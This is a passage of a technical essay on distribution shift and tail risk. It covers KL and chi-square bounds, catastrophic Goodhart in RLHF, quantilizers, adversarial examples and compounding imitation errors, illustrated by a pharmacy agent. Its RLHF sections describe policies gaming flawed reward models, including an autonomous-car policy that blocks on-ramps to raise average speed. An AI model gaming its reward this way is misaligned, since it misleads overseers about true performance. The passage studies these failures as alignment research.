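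One response is to cap the cost, but the worst expected cost then depends heavily on the cap. For the 1/t² cost and a KL radius of 0.01 nats, counting every loss above $1 million as $1 million gives a worst expected cost of more than $500 per order. Raising the cap to $1 billion increases that figure to more than $300,000.

Changing the divergence can work better. A chi-square ball around a power law such as 1/t³ allows somewhat heavier tails, but not arbitrarily heavy ones. Blanchet and Murthy's formula gives a worst-case probability of exceeding t that shrinks like 1/t^1.5. But chi-square divergence can be too strict for a lognormal model, whose tail is heavier than exponential but lighter than any power law. Kruse and colleagues show that a chi-square ball around a lognormal contains no power laws, although limited data often cannot distinguish a lognormal from a power law. They construct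 divergences between KL and chi-square for such models. The analyst chooses how heavy a tail to allow, which still requires a judgement about losses that nobody has observed.

Their objection is persuasive for the pharmacy, because its ordinary business is unlikely to favour the costliest orders so strongly. It is less persuasive when a process searches for extreme values, as training a policy to maximise a score does.

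### Training as a reweighting

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a common way to train language models. Developers collect people's judgements of a model's responses and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements as a score. They then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual objective:

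maximise average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here π is the policy in training, π₀ is the base policy (often the language model before this stage), and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the policy would maximise the score alone and might exploit the reward model's errors.

P is now the distribution of the base policy's responses, and Q is the distribution of the trained policy's responses. A language model gives almost every possible text some positive probability, so training reweights responses that the base policy could already produce. The best policy for this objective multiplies the base probability of each response by a factor proportional to e^(reward/β), provided the average of e^(reward/β) under P is finite. This is the exponential tilt that the KL adversary used, with the reward in place of the cost.

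*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines whether the KL penalty protects against a flawed reward. The paper writes the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the reward model's error. Whether the penalty protects against this error depends on the tail of X's distribution.

Theorem 1 generalizes the pharmacy calculation. For any heavy-tailed distribution, any target mean and any positive KL radius, some distribution within that radius has a mean above the target. Theorem 2 covers light-tailed distributions, for which a bounded KL divergence keeps the mean bounded, and the increase in the mean goes to zero as the divergence does.

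Theorem 3 extends the first result to policies that write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assumes that the score depends only on the finished text. The proof makes all texts that score above some threshold more frequent by a common factor, and all others less frequent by another. It then derives the next-token probabilities that produce this new distribution. Texts with equal scores keep their relative frequencies, so the new distribution of texts diverges from the original no more than the new distribution of scores does.

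Together, these theorems imply that the average reward can grow without limit while the true value stays about the same. Suppose the reward model's errors follow the 1/t² distribution. A policy that produces an error above one million once in 10,000 responses raises its average score by about 200, with a KL divergence of only 0.0017 nats from the base policy. The other 9,999 responses are like the base policy's, so users get almost no benefit from the training.

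Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The name suggests more harm than the theorem implies. The trained policy is no better than the base policy, and if the distribution of harm also has a light tail, it cannot be much worse at a small KL divergence. A rare response that could do unlimited damage would need a separate analysis.

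Theorem 4 covers the optimistic case, in which V and X are independent, both have light tails and V has no upper limit. Weakening the penalty then makes the average true value grow without limit. Independence matters because the tilt e^((V + X)/β) then splits into one factor for V and another for X. Suppose V and X are both standard normal and the policy may use 2 nats. Maximising the score raises V by 1.41 standard deviations, less than the 2 it would gain from training on V itself, because some of the optimisation goes into raising the error X.

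The error's tails also matter when KL divergence is not involved. Kwa and colleagues consider an agent that picks at random among responses whose score exceeds a threshold, with an error independent of V. If the error's tail is heavy enough, raising the threshold brings the average of V back to the base policy's average, because nearly every one of the highest scores comes from a huge error. If the tail is light enough, the average of V grows without limit as the threshold rises.

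### What the reward models' scores look like

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random token sequences with each of two open reward models, one built on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and the other the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences generated by the language model Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia scores on random tokens and the Starling scores on Llama's text looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

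Random samples give little information about the extreme tail, so they also used an optimisation method to search for texts that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the natural logarithm of Llama's probability of writing it was about −1,340. A policy that produced this text 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and raise its average score by less than 0.03. The same strategy works well on a Pareto reward, but for these models it gains very little reward for such a large divergence.

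This is limited evidence that the danger is absent. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and light-tailed scores do not strictly prove that the errors are light-tailed. More recent work still gives little sign that heavy tails occur naturally. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, say that common open reward models often look approximately light-tailed on prompts similar to their training prompts, and they deliberately made the rewards heavy-tailed in one set of experiments.

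A model with a finite context window has finitely many possible inputs, so its scores have a maximum and the theorem can only hold approximately, for scores that range very widely. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the theorem shows that bad policies exist but not that training finds them. They think it more likely that the reward and the KL divergence would both grow during training, in which case the true value might grow too. But they expect little gain in true value if developers hold the divergence fixed. A policy could then keep raising its score by making its rare exploits more extreme while the quality of its ordinary responses declined.

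The assumption that errors are independent of true quality seems to be the weakest in the optimistic case. Leo Gao and colleagues had earlier found that optimising a reward model too hard reduces true performance, which shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably depend on true quality. They also give a light-tailed example in which the error averages zero at every level of true quality, but varies widely for middling responses and is always zero for the rest. Selecting for very high scores then picks out middling responses.

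Developers could avoid the problem of heavy tails by capping the reward, but this can introduce a new error when the true stakes are heavy-tailed. A stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no more incentive to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one.

### Low average error with bounded rewards

A learned reward can produce a bad policy even when every reward lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a reward model is exactly right except on one response, which the base policy produces one time in a million. The model scores that response 1, higher than any other, although its true value is 0. The model's average error under the base policy is only one in a million, but a policy that maximises the score without any penalty will produce the bad response every time. If other responses have true values of almost 1, that policy's regret (its shortfall from the best policy) is close to 1, the maximum.

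A KL limit helps here because the cost is bounded. As with the pharmacy's dangerous approvals, a limit of 0.01 nats keeps the bad response to at most 0.16% of the policy's output, but a limit of 10 nats allows up to 76%. A reward model's average error on the base policy's responses therefore means little until we know how far training will move the policy.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to the base policy. It calls a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the states and actions the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

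In one example, a few autonomous cars help regulate traffic among human drivers. The designer wants short journeys but rewards high average speed, because the two are correlated in ordinary driving. A policy trained on this reward learns to stop the autonomous cars on motorway on-ramps, blocking the cars behind them. Traffic on the motorway then moves faster while the blocked cars wait indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the designer could not foresee the failure from the correlation in their driving.

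### Quantilizers and capped density ratios

One reply is to limit how much training can raise the probability of any action. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer that does this. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction a. The base distribution might be the actions a human would take, weighted by how likely the human is to take them.

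Picking this way caps the density ratio at 1/a, so for any cost that is never negative,

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/a) × expected cost of the base distribution

A quantilizer that picks from the top 1% of actions has at most 100 times the base distribution's expected cost, even if the cost has no maximum. For the 1/t² cost with mean $2, the limit is $200. If the quantilizer's utility function ranked the costliest actions highest, its expected cost would be only $20. Its KL divergence from the base distribution would be 4.6 nats, over 2,000 times the amount that let the KL adversary reach $202. Its expected cost would still be lower because it cannot put as much weight on the most extreme actions.

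Choosing the highest-scoring of n responses from the policy has a similar effect. It makes no response more than n times as likely as before. If scores follow the 1/t² distribution, the best of 100 has an average score of about 18, with a KL divergence of 3.6 nats. Zhang and colleagues find that best-of-n selection avoids the severe form of catastrophic Goodhart for a large class of heavy-tailed rewards.

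Taylor also shows that quantilizing is optimal among strategies with this kind of cost guarantee. But if the base distribution already has a high expected cost, multiplying that cost by 100 may be unacceptable, and if the distribution contains no good actions, the quantilizer won't find any. MIRI warns that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and capping the density ratio at 100 for each decision allows a much larger ratio over a series of decisions.

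### Chi-square penalties on visited states

Laidlaw and colleagues keep a penalty during training but change what it measures. The usual penalty compares the actions that the two policies choose in each state. Theirs compares how often the policies visit each combination of state and action, and it uses chi-square divergence instead of KL divergence. Let R be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy, and measure each gain in standard deviations under that policy. Their theorem is

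true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − R²) × chi-square divergence)) / R

The reasoning is similar to that for the variance bound above. We can split the proxy into a part proportional to the true reward and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it under the base policy. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how much the remainder can contribute to the proxy's gain, so any gain beyond that limit must come from the true reward. With a correlation of 0.9 and a chi-square divergence of 1, a proxy gain of 0.8 guarantees a true gain of about 0.40, but a proxy gain of 0.4 would not guarantee any true gain.

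The experiments tested the penalties in five environments. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with the best penalty strength for each method. Higher numbers are better.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on visited states and actions | Chi-square on visited states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
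| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

In the insulin environment, nearly all the benefit came from penalising changes in the states visited instead of changes in actions alone. Giving slightly less insulin at each step is a small change in actions, but over time it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. In RLHF, the two penalties are equivalent because each response is a single decision. Switching from KL to chi-square made a large difference only in the tomato grid. In RLHF, the 0.13 advantage of chi-square is smaller than the variation between KL runs.

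These results are stronger evidence for measuring visited states than for abandoning KL divergence. They do not directly test the heavy-tailed case, where the choice of divergence should matter most. Kwa and colleagues point out that their result about KL divergence also applies to a penalty on visited states.

Zhang and colleagues address heavy tails with a penalty based on Rényi divergence. For an order α above 1, this is

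ln(E[w^α]) / (α − 1)

where the average is over the base policy's responses. At order 2 it equals ln(1 + chi-square divergence), so it also grows quickly when a few responses become much more likely. They prove that a limit on this divergence keeps the average proxy reward finite for a class of heavy-tailed rewards. In their experiments, with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on the reward model, higher-order Rényi penalties kept the proxy reward closer to a more trusted reward than KL penalties did.

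Their theorem covers some heavy tails but not power laws such as 1/t³, because it requires the probability of extreme rewards to fall at least as fast as e^(−t^θ), up to constants, for some positive θ. Its bound also allows a fixed increase in reward even as the divergence goes to zero. At order 2, the variance bound is tighter for small shifts and covers the 1/t³ case. Both bounds apply to the proxy reward, so neither proves that the true value has improved.

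### Making the reward itself more cautious

Some recent methods try to correct the reward instead of relying on the distance between policies. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, replace a single score with a probability distribution over the possible rewards for a response. A worst-case analysis with KL divergence then gives the cautious score

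−β × ln(E[e^(−reward/β)])

Suppose a response is equally likely to have a reward of 0 or one million, and β is 1. Its average reward is 500,000, but its cautious score is only 0.69, so the policy gains little from pursuing a huge but doubtful reward. The method cannot help if the reward model wrongly puts almost all its probability on the million.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that a policy trained on a deliberately pessimistic reward performed better without a KL penalty than with one. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) steers training towards policies whose reward changes little when their parameters change slightly, because it finds that the reward model is more accurate for such policies. This method outperformed a KL penalty in a range of language-model experiments. Both results suggest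 that a policy can move far from its base without exploiting the reward, provided the reward stays accurate on the policy's outputs. Neither paper bounds the effect of a rare, extreme error that remains in the reward.

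## Shifts that move inputs into the failure region

An adversary who can move inputs, rather than only reweight them, can cause failures that had probability zero under P, even if every move is tiny. We again assume that each failure causes the same bounded loss, so the adversary only wants to raise the failure rate q.

Suppose a second pharmacy agent handles methotrexate correctly but ignores decimal points when it reads a patient's weight. It checks each dose by dividing the dose by the weight. As long as the pharmacy records weights in whole kilograms, the fault has no effect. Then the pharmacy installs the scale that reads 0.001 kilograms too high. A 70-kilogram patient is recorded as 70.001, and the agent reads 70,001, so any dose looks tiny. If one order in 500 contains an overdose that the agent used to stop, the failure rate goes from zero to 0.002, or 20 dangerous approvals a day.

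No KL or chi-square radius would have covered this shift. But *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) points out that, for any outcome, a Wasserstein ball with a radius above zero includes distributions that give it some probability. How much depends on how far away the outcome is.

### Limits on each move and on the average move

Let F be the failure region and d(x, F) the distance from an input x to the nearest failing input. If the adversary may move every input by at most e, it can turn x into a failure exactly when d(x, F) is at most e. The worst failure rate is therefore

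q = P(d(x, F) ≤ e)

The adversarial risk is the probability that an input lies in the failure region or within distance e of it. An adversarial example is an input that someone has moved a short way into the failure region. Machine-learning researchers usually assume that the move is too small to change the right answer.

*Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) and *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* (2020) prove that the adversarial risk equals the worst failure rate over a set of shifted distributions. The set contains every distribution Q made from P by moving probability mass a distance of at most e. Measuring a model's adversarial risk therefore also measures its exposure to these shifts.

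The Wasserstein distance limits only the average movement, so an adversary can leave most inputs alone and move a few a long way. It does best by moving the inputs nearest to F into F first, then working outwards until the average movement reaches the radius r. *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (2016) proves that the worst case is again the probability of an enlarged failure region, and how far that region extends beyond F depends on r.

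A simpler bound needs only one line of reasoning. Each input that starts at a distance of a or more uses up at least a of movement, so such inputs can supply at most a fraction r/a of all situations. This gives

q ≤ P(d(x, F) < a) + r/a

A third agent fails only for patients over 300 kilograms, and the heaviest patient under P weighs 290. If no recorded weight can change by more than 0.001 kilograms, this agent never fails. If 0.001 kilograms is only the average change, the adversary can raise one recorded weight in 10,000 by 10 kilograms and leave the rest unchanged. The failure rate can then be as high as 0.001/10, or one in 10,000, which is one dangerous approval a day. For the agent that ignores decimal points, a much smaller average change is enough, because changing the recorded weight by 0.001 kilograms only on the overdoses makes an average change of 0.000002 kilograms.

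These results depend heavily on the choice of distance. Birghila and colleagues show that if the distance between two losses is the difference between their squares, the worst-case probability of a loss above x eventually falls like the radius divided by x², instead of the radius divided by x, provided P's own tail falls faster. Similarly, changing "weekly" to "daily" on a medication order is a small shift if distance is the number of fields changed, but it is a very large change clinically.

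Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, use adversarial risk to study shifts such as the one from a simulator to the real environment. They derive upper and lower bounds on this risk using only the training data and almost no assumptions about the data distribution P. The bounds also apply to larger shifts in the input than the model was trained to withstand. They prove these bounds for support vector regression, which predicts a band of likely values, and for a wider class of optimisation-based methods.

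Each of these worst cases depends mainly on how much of P lies near the failures, and only slightly on the original failure rate p.

### Why rare failures can be close to most inputs

In a space with thousands of dimensions, a region that holds a millionth of the probability can be close to most points, whereas in everyday three-dimensional space such a region is usually far from them.

Suppose an input is a list of n independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. The list's typical length, meaning its straight-line distance from the centre, is s√n. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, so random noise across the whole picture has a length of about 55s. But the noise usually extends only about s from the centre in any single direction, because its length combines thousands of small, independent contributions.

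Now suppose the agent fails whenever the input goes too far in one particular direction. The failure region is then a half-space, which means everything on the far side of a flat boundary. If it has probability p, its boundary is at a distance of

−s Φ⁻¹(p)

from the centre, where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number is below t. For p equal to one in a million, the distance is 4.75s. For one in a trillion, it is 7.03s. Making the failures a million times rarer pushes the boundary only 48% further away, and it is still far closer to the centre than a typical noise vector is.

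If every input can move by up to e, the failure rate becomes

q = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + e/s)

| Largest move allowed | Share of typical noise length | Worst q from p = 10⁻⁶ | Worst q from p = 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1s | 1.8% | 0.000087 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 2s | 3.6% | 0.0029 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 3s | 5.4% | 0.040 | 0.000027 |
| 4.75s | 8.6% | 0.50 | 0.011 |
| 7.03s | 12.7% | 0.99 | 0.50 |

The moves in the table all go directly toward the boundary. If each input instead moved 4.75s in its own random direction, the failure rate would rise only from one in a million to about 1.09 in a million, because nearly all of a random move is in directions that make no difference to the agent. A shift of the same size can therefore be harmless or disastrous, depending on whether something directs it toward the boundary.

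A half-space is also the best case, by the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Among all regions of probability p under this distribution, a half-space has the least probability within any distance e of it. The values of q in the table are therefore minimums for any agent with the same p. For example, an agent that fails when any one of the 3,072 numbers is too large needs a threshold of about 6.18s to keep p at one in a million. The largest number in a typical input is already about 3.51s, so the median distance to a failure is only 2.67s, compared with 4.75s for the half-space.

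Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure. In a concentrated distribution, most of the probability lies close to any region that isn't extremely small.

### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, tested whether geometry like this could explain adversarial examples. Its artificial task used two spheres in 500 dimensions with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. A neural network was given a random point from one of the spheres and had to tell which sphere it came from.

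A network trained on 50 million points made no mistakes when tested on 20 million new ones. A search for mistakes then started from random points and repeatedly nudged each one in the direction that most increased the network's loss, while keeping it on the same sphere. On the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest mistake found was 0.18, while the closest two among 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. The search can miss the nearest mistake, so the true average may be lower.

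Because the search never left the sphere, these failures were possible under P. Random testing simply had almost no chance of finding them.

Gilmer and colleagues also proved a version of the half-space result for spheres. For any network with error rate p in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest mistake on the inner sphere is at most roughly −Φ⁻¹(p)/√n. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of one in a million gives a limit of 0.21. Even an error rate of 10⁻²⁰ gives a limit of only 0.41, while two random points on the sphere are typically 1.41 apart. The researchers trained 60 networks of three designs, and the measured distances were always close to this limit. They could make this comparison only while a network still made enough mistakes to count in a million samples.

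A simpler network in the same study shows how such rare mistakes arise. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid with 500 coefficients, and it classifies every point correctly if they all lie within a certain range. After training on a million points, more than half of the coefficients were outside that range. The errors in different directions almost always cancelled out, so the network made no mistakes on 20 million test points. The paper gives its error rate as 10⁻²⁰ in one place and 10⁻¹¹ in another. With unlimited training data, the same network learned a perfect boundary. But when the researchers started a network at a perfect boundary and trained it further, its average loss improved while adversarial examples appeared, because failures this rare barely affect the average.

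The theorem applies only to a classifier that makes some mistakes, so a classifier for the spheres isn't inevitably vulnerable. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that a method based on the distances between training points gives a nearly perfect classifier for this task, even under attack and with a modest amount of data. Achieving this with standard neural networks becomes much harder as the number of dimensions grows.

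### From errors in noise to adversarial examples

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) applied the half-space calculation to real image classifiers in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. They took P to be a single photograph plus Gaussian noise, so they did not have to assume anything about how natural photographs are distributed.

If a classifier with a flat boundary gets 1% of noisy copies wrong when s is 0.1, the formula puts its nearest error about 0.23 from the clean picture. In 3,072 dimensions, the noisy copies are about 5.54 away. A 1% error rate under heavy noise is therefore reason to expect an error more than twenty times closer to the clean picture than the noisy copies are.

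The half-space prediction assumes a flat boundary, which neural networks don't have, so the researchers tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and ImageNet, a set of larger ones. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then searched for the nearest error. For most pictures, the distance to that error was close to the prediction, both in ordinary networks and in networks trained on noisy images. A network trained on adversarial examples departed most from the prediction, with errors further away than predicted.

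The half-space model's prediction is rough for individual pictures. For one photograph of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies were classified as a miniature poodle. The model predicted a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. But a search for any wrong answer found a different error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

In a second test, Ford and colleagues measured the distance to the nearest error from noisy pictures instead of clean ones. The isoperimetric inequality sets a strict upper limit on the median of this distance, and all five networks were already close to it. The networks could therefore increase this distance much further only by making fewer errors in noise.

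The same study reports a harmful shift that nobody intended. One ImageNet network was 57% accurate on pictures with severe noise but 10% accurate on the published versions of the same noisy pictures, which had gone through JPEG compression. People can barely see the difference. These errors are far more common than one in a million, but the example shows that an ordinary processing step can sometimes move inputs in a harmful direction.

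Training a network to withstand one kind of shift may not protect it against another. Training on adversarial examples helped a CIFAR-10 network handle noise and blur better, but under the most severe contrast change it was 55.3% accurate, compared with 85.7% for an ordinary network. Kuhn and colleagues relate such training to distributionally robust optimisation, where the choice of distance also determines which shifts a model learns to withstand.

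### Natural data may be less concentrated

Photographs do not follow a Gaussian distribution, although the noise added to a single photograph does by construction. Natural images may vary a lot in a few directions and hardly at all in others. If so, a failure region could be much farther from most of them than the sphere or Gaussian results suggest.

Gilmer and colleagues raised this objection themselves, using MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They constructed a failure region, a half-space, that contained 1% of the digits but was on average 6.59 away from a digit. For an ordinary network that got 0.7% of digits wrong, the average distance from a digit to an error was only 1.3. They constructed a second half-space in a direction in which the digits hardly vary. It contained only 0.01% of the digits, but its average distance was 0.084, almost eighty times closer than the first.

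In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) based a measurement on this objection. They set a required error rate, then searched for a region that contained at least that share of the images and had as few other images as possible within reach of an attack. For attacks that change each pixel by a limited amount, they covered dense clusters of images with boxes and used everything outside the boxes as the region. For attacks with a limited total distance, they used a union of balls. They then compared the best regions they found with the published results of networks trained to resist attacks.

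| Images and allowed change | Network's error without attack | Network's error under attack | Share of images in constructed region | Share in or within reach of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, each pixel by 0.3 | 1.20% | 10.70% | 1.35% | 8.28% |
| MNIST, total distance 1.5 | 1.00% | 20.00% | 1.08% | 2.12% |
| CIFAR-10, each pixel by 8/255 | 12.70% | 52.96% | 14.22% | 29.21% |

In the first row, the network is close to the best region that Mahloujifar and colleagues found. In the other two, an attack can turn far more images into errors than concentration makes unavoidable. On CIFAR-10, concentration can account for an error rate under attack of at most about 29%, and the network's was 53%. The researchers conclude that concentration is not the only cause of the vulnerability and that more robust classifiers may be possible. They did not show how to train one, and a network may not be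 able to learn an error region like the best ones they found.

Later work supports this conclusion. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) repeated the measurement with half-spaces as the candidate regions. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that this gave more accurate estimates and strengthened the case that concentration explains only a small part of the problem. It argues that any limit on robustness must also account for the images' labels, which concentration ignores.

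The objection weakens the claim that rare failures must be close to most natural inputs, but it doesn't show that a trained network's failures are far away. In most of these comparisons, the failures were closer than the geometry required, which is worse for anyone using the network but leaves more room for improvement. Neither the formula for the worst failure rate nor the example of the faulty scale depends on concentration.

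The attack results in the table come from networks published in 2018 and 2019, so they don't describe the robustness of current classifiers. The underlying problem was still open in 2025, when Campi and colleagues cited evidence that training on adversarial examples can worsen overfitting and reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, argues that high-dimensional geometry alone probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples, partly because real data may have low-dimensional structure and because simple mathematical distances match human perception poorly.

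None of the measurements on natural images involved failures as rare as one in a million. Mahloujifar and colleagues required error rates of at least 1%, and neither MNIST nor CIFAR-10 contains a million images, so a failure region that rare would probably contain no images from either dataset. For an agent that almost never fails in testing, the practical approach is to start from ordinary inputs and search outwards for failures, as Gilmer and colleagues did on the spheres. Finding a failure nearby proves that a small shift can cause one, but the search can also miss nearby failures that exist.

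## How small errors build up over an agent's run

So far the pharmacy's agent has judged each order separately, as a classifier does, and its answer to one order hasn't affected the next. Many agents instead take a series of actions, each of which changes what they see next, so they help create their own distribution shift. P is the distribution of states in such an agent's training data, and Q is the distribution of states it reaches by itself. The two can differ even if the world hasn't changed. We assume the loss at each step is between 0 and 1.

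Suppose the pharmacy gives its agent a second job, renewing weekly methotrexate prescriptions for arthritis patients. The agent learned the job by copying pharmacists, who add folic acid to limit the side effects. One week the agent leaves out the folic acid, so the next week it reads a record in which the last prescription had none. The pharmacists' records almost never contain this omission, because a pharmacist would have corrected it. The agent treats the omission as the patient's normal treatment and repeats it, so one error has made the next more likely.

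### From one step to a whole run

Suppose that at every step, given the same history, the probabilities of what happens next differ between P and Q by at most d in total variation. We can generate a run from each distribution side by side so that, if the two have agreed so far, they agree on the next step with probability at least 1 − d. They then agree for all T steps with probability at least (1 − d)^T, which gives

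TV between whole runs ≤ 1 − (1 − d)^T

If P and Q differ by d = 0.001 in total variation at each step, the distributions of runs of T = 1,000 steps can differ by at most 63%. The difference reaches this limit if, at each step, Q gives probability 0.001 to something that never happens under P. It is much smaller if Q only shifts probability between common outcomes. For example, a coin that lands heads 50.1% of the time also differs from a fair coin by 0.001, but the distributions of 1,000 tosses differ by at most 3.2%.

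KL divergence captures this difference because it adds up over steps:

KL for the whole run = sum over steps of the average KL at that step

The average at each step is over the histories that occur under Q. The coin's divergence is 0.000002 nats per toss, or 0.002 nats for a thousand tosses, so Pinsker's inequality gives the 3.2%.

| Measure | Limit at each step | Resulting limit over 1,000 steps |
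|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.001 | 0.632 |
| KL divergence | 0.001 nats | 1 nat |
| Chi-square divergence | 0.001 | 1.72 |
| Largest density ratio | 1.001 | 2.72 |

The last two limits grow exponentially with the number of steps. If the density ratio is at most 1.01 at each step, it can reach about 21,000 over a thousand steps, so a disaster that would otherwise happen in one run in a million could happen in one run in 48.

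### Why imitation can cost T²e

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to predict what an expert did in each recorded state. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that the performance gap between such a policy and the expert can grow with the square of the run's length. Let e be the rate at which the policy disagrees with the expert, averaged over the T steps of the expert's own runs.

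Until the first disagreement, the policy is in a state that the expert would also have reached, so e still describes its behaviour. Summing over the steps, the chance of any disagreement during a run is at most Te. After the first one, e says nothing about what the policy will do, and it may pay the maximum cost of 1 at every remaining step. This gives

extra cost ≤ Te × T = T²e

This follows from applying the earlier bound for bounded costs to whole runs. The largest possible cost is T, and the distributions over runs differ by at most Te in total variation.

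With e = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10. If errors did not compound, and each had a cost of 1, the expected cost would be Te, or 0.1. The pharmacy's agent would reach the bound if it left folic acid out of 10% of patients' first prescriptions and never put it back. It would be wrong about one prescription in 1,000 on the pharmacists' own records, but its patients would miss an average of ten doses each over 100 weeks. If the first omission were equally likely in any week, they would miss an average of 4.9 doses.

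Errors can compound even when they sometimes cancel out. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from its own previous output. For the same e and T, the paper's formula gives 4.7 mistakes.

Compounding has just as strong an effect when errors are rare. Suppose an agent errs once in a million steps on the expert's states, and each run lasts 1,000 steps. If errors did not compound, the agent would average one error per thousand runs. The T²e bound allows an average of one error per run.

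### Collecting data where the agent goes

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It first trains a policy on the expert's runs. It then runs that policy, records the action the expert would take in each state the policy visits, adds these state-action pairs to the dataset and trains a new policy on everything collected so far. After repeating this many times, it keeps the policy that performs best in validation. The expert can take some of the actions in early rounds, so that a poor first policy doesn't spend all its time in irrelevant states.

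In the folic acid example, the new data would include records with the folic acid missing, each labelled with the pharmacist's correction. The agent could then learn to correct its own omission.

The guarantee depends on how well the expert can recover. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and let e now be the error rate on the agent's own states. Then

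extra cost ≤ uTe

We can prove this by letting the agent act for the first t steps and the expert finish the run. Moving the handover one step later adds cost only if the agent and expert disagree at that step, and then at most u. Summing over all the steps gives the bound.

A pharmacist can restore folic acid a week later, so u is about 1 and the total loss grows linearly with T. Nobody can reverse a fatal poisoning, so u can be as large as T, which brings back the quadratic bound. DAgger can still make a fatal error less likely, but it can't reduce the harm that error does.

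The error rate e may also be higher than it was in the expert's states. DAgger's theorem guarantees a policy nearly as good as the best single policy for all the states collected, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT. If no available policy handles the unusual states well, e stays high. DAgger also requires an imperfect agent to act during training, so the pharmacy could safely use it only with simulated patients.

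### When plain imitation is enough

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) argue that behaviour cloning can often keep error from growing with the square of the run's length, without new data from the expert. They train the policy with the logarithmic loss, which penalises it for giving a low probability to an action the expert took. Language models usually learn to predict text with the same loss.

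The older analysis first bounds the error per step and then multiplies by the length of the run. Foster and colleagues show that each part of that argument is tight, but that combining them is too pessimistic for this method. They bound the difference between whole runs directly. For a deterministic expert, n recorded runs, a finite set of N candidate policies and a largest total cost R, the extra cost is at most on the order of

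R × ln(N)/n

If ln(N) is 100 and n is 100,000, the policy departs from the expert in roughly one run in 1,000, however long the runs are. If T is 100 and the policy can lose at most 1 unit of reward per step, it loses at most about 0.1 per run on average. The T²e bound of 10 is still correct, but a policy would reach it only by departing from the expert in 10% of runs, and training on 100,000 complete runs would almost certainly rule out such a policy.

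The result requires the same policy to act at every step, because learning a separate one for each step brings back a factor of T. If the expert's actions are random, quadratic growth is unavoidable in general, although a condition similar to recoverability makes the growth linear. In the paper's experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer runs did not increase the policy's shortfall. The results for text generation were similar but less clear.

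The candidate policies must also include the expert's own. A pharmacist who sees the dates of past diagnoses may act in ways that an agent without those dates can't copy. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that errors can then grow with the length of the run, even under the logarithmic loss. Enough data and computation could avoid this, but efficient algorithms can only improve on ordinary training up to a limit.

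### Exponential growth with continuous actions

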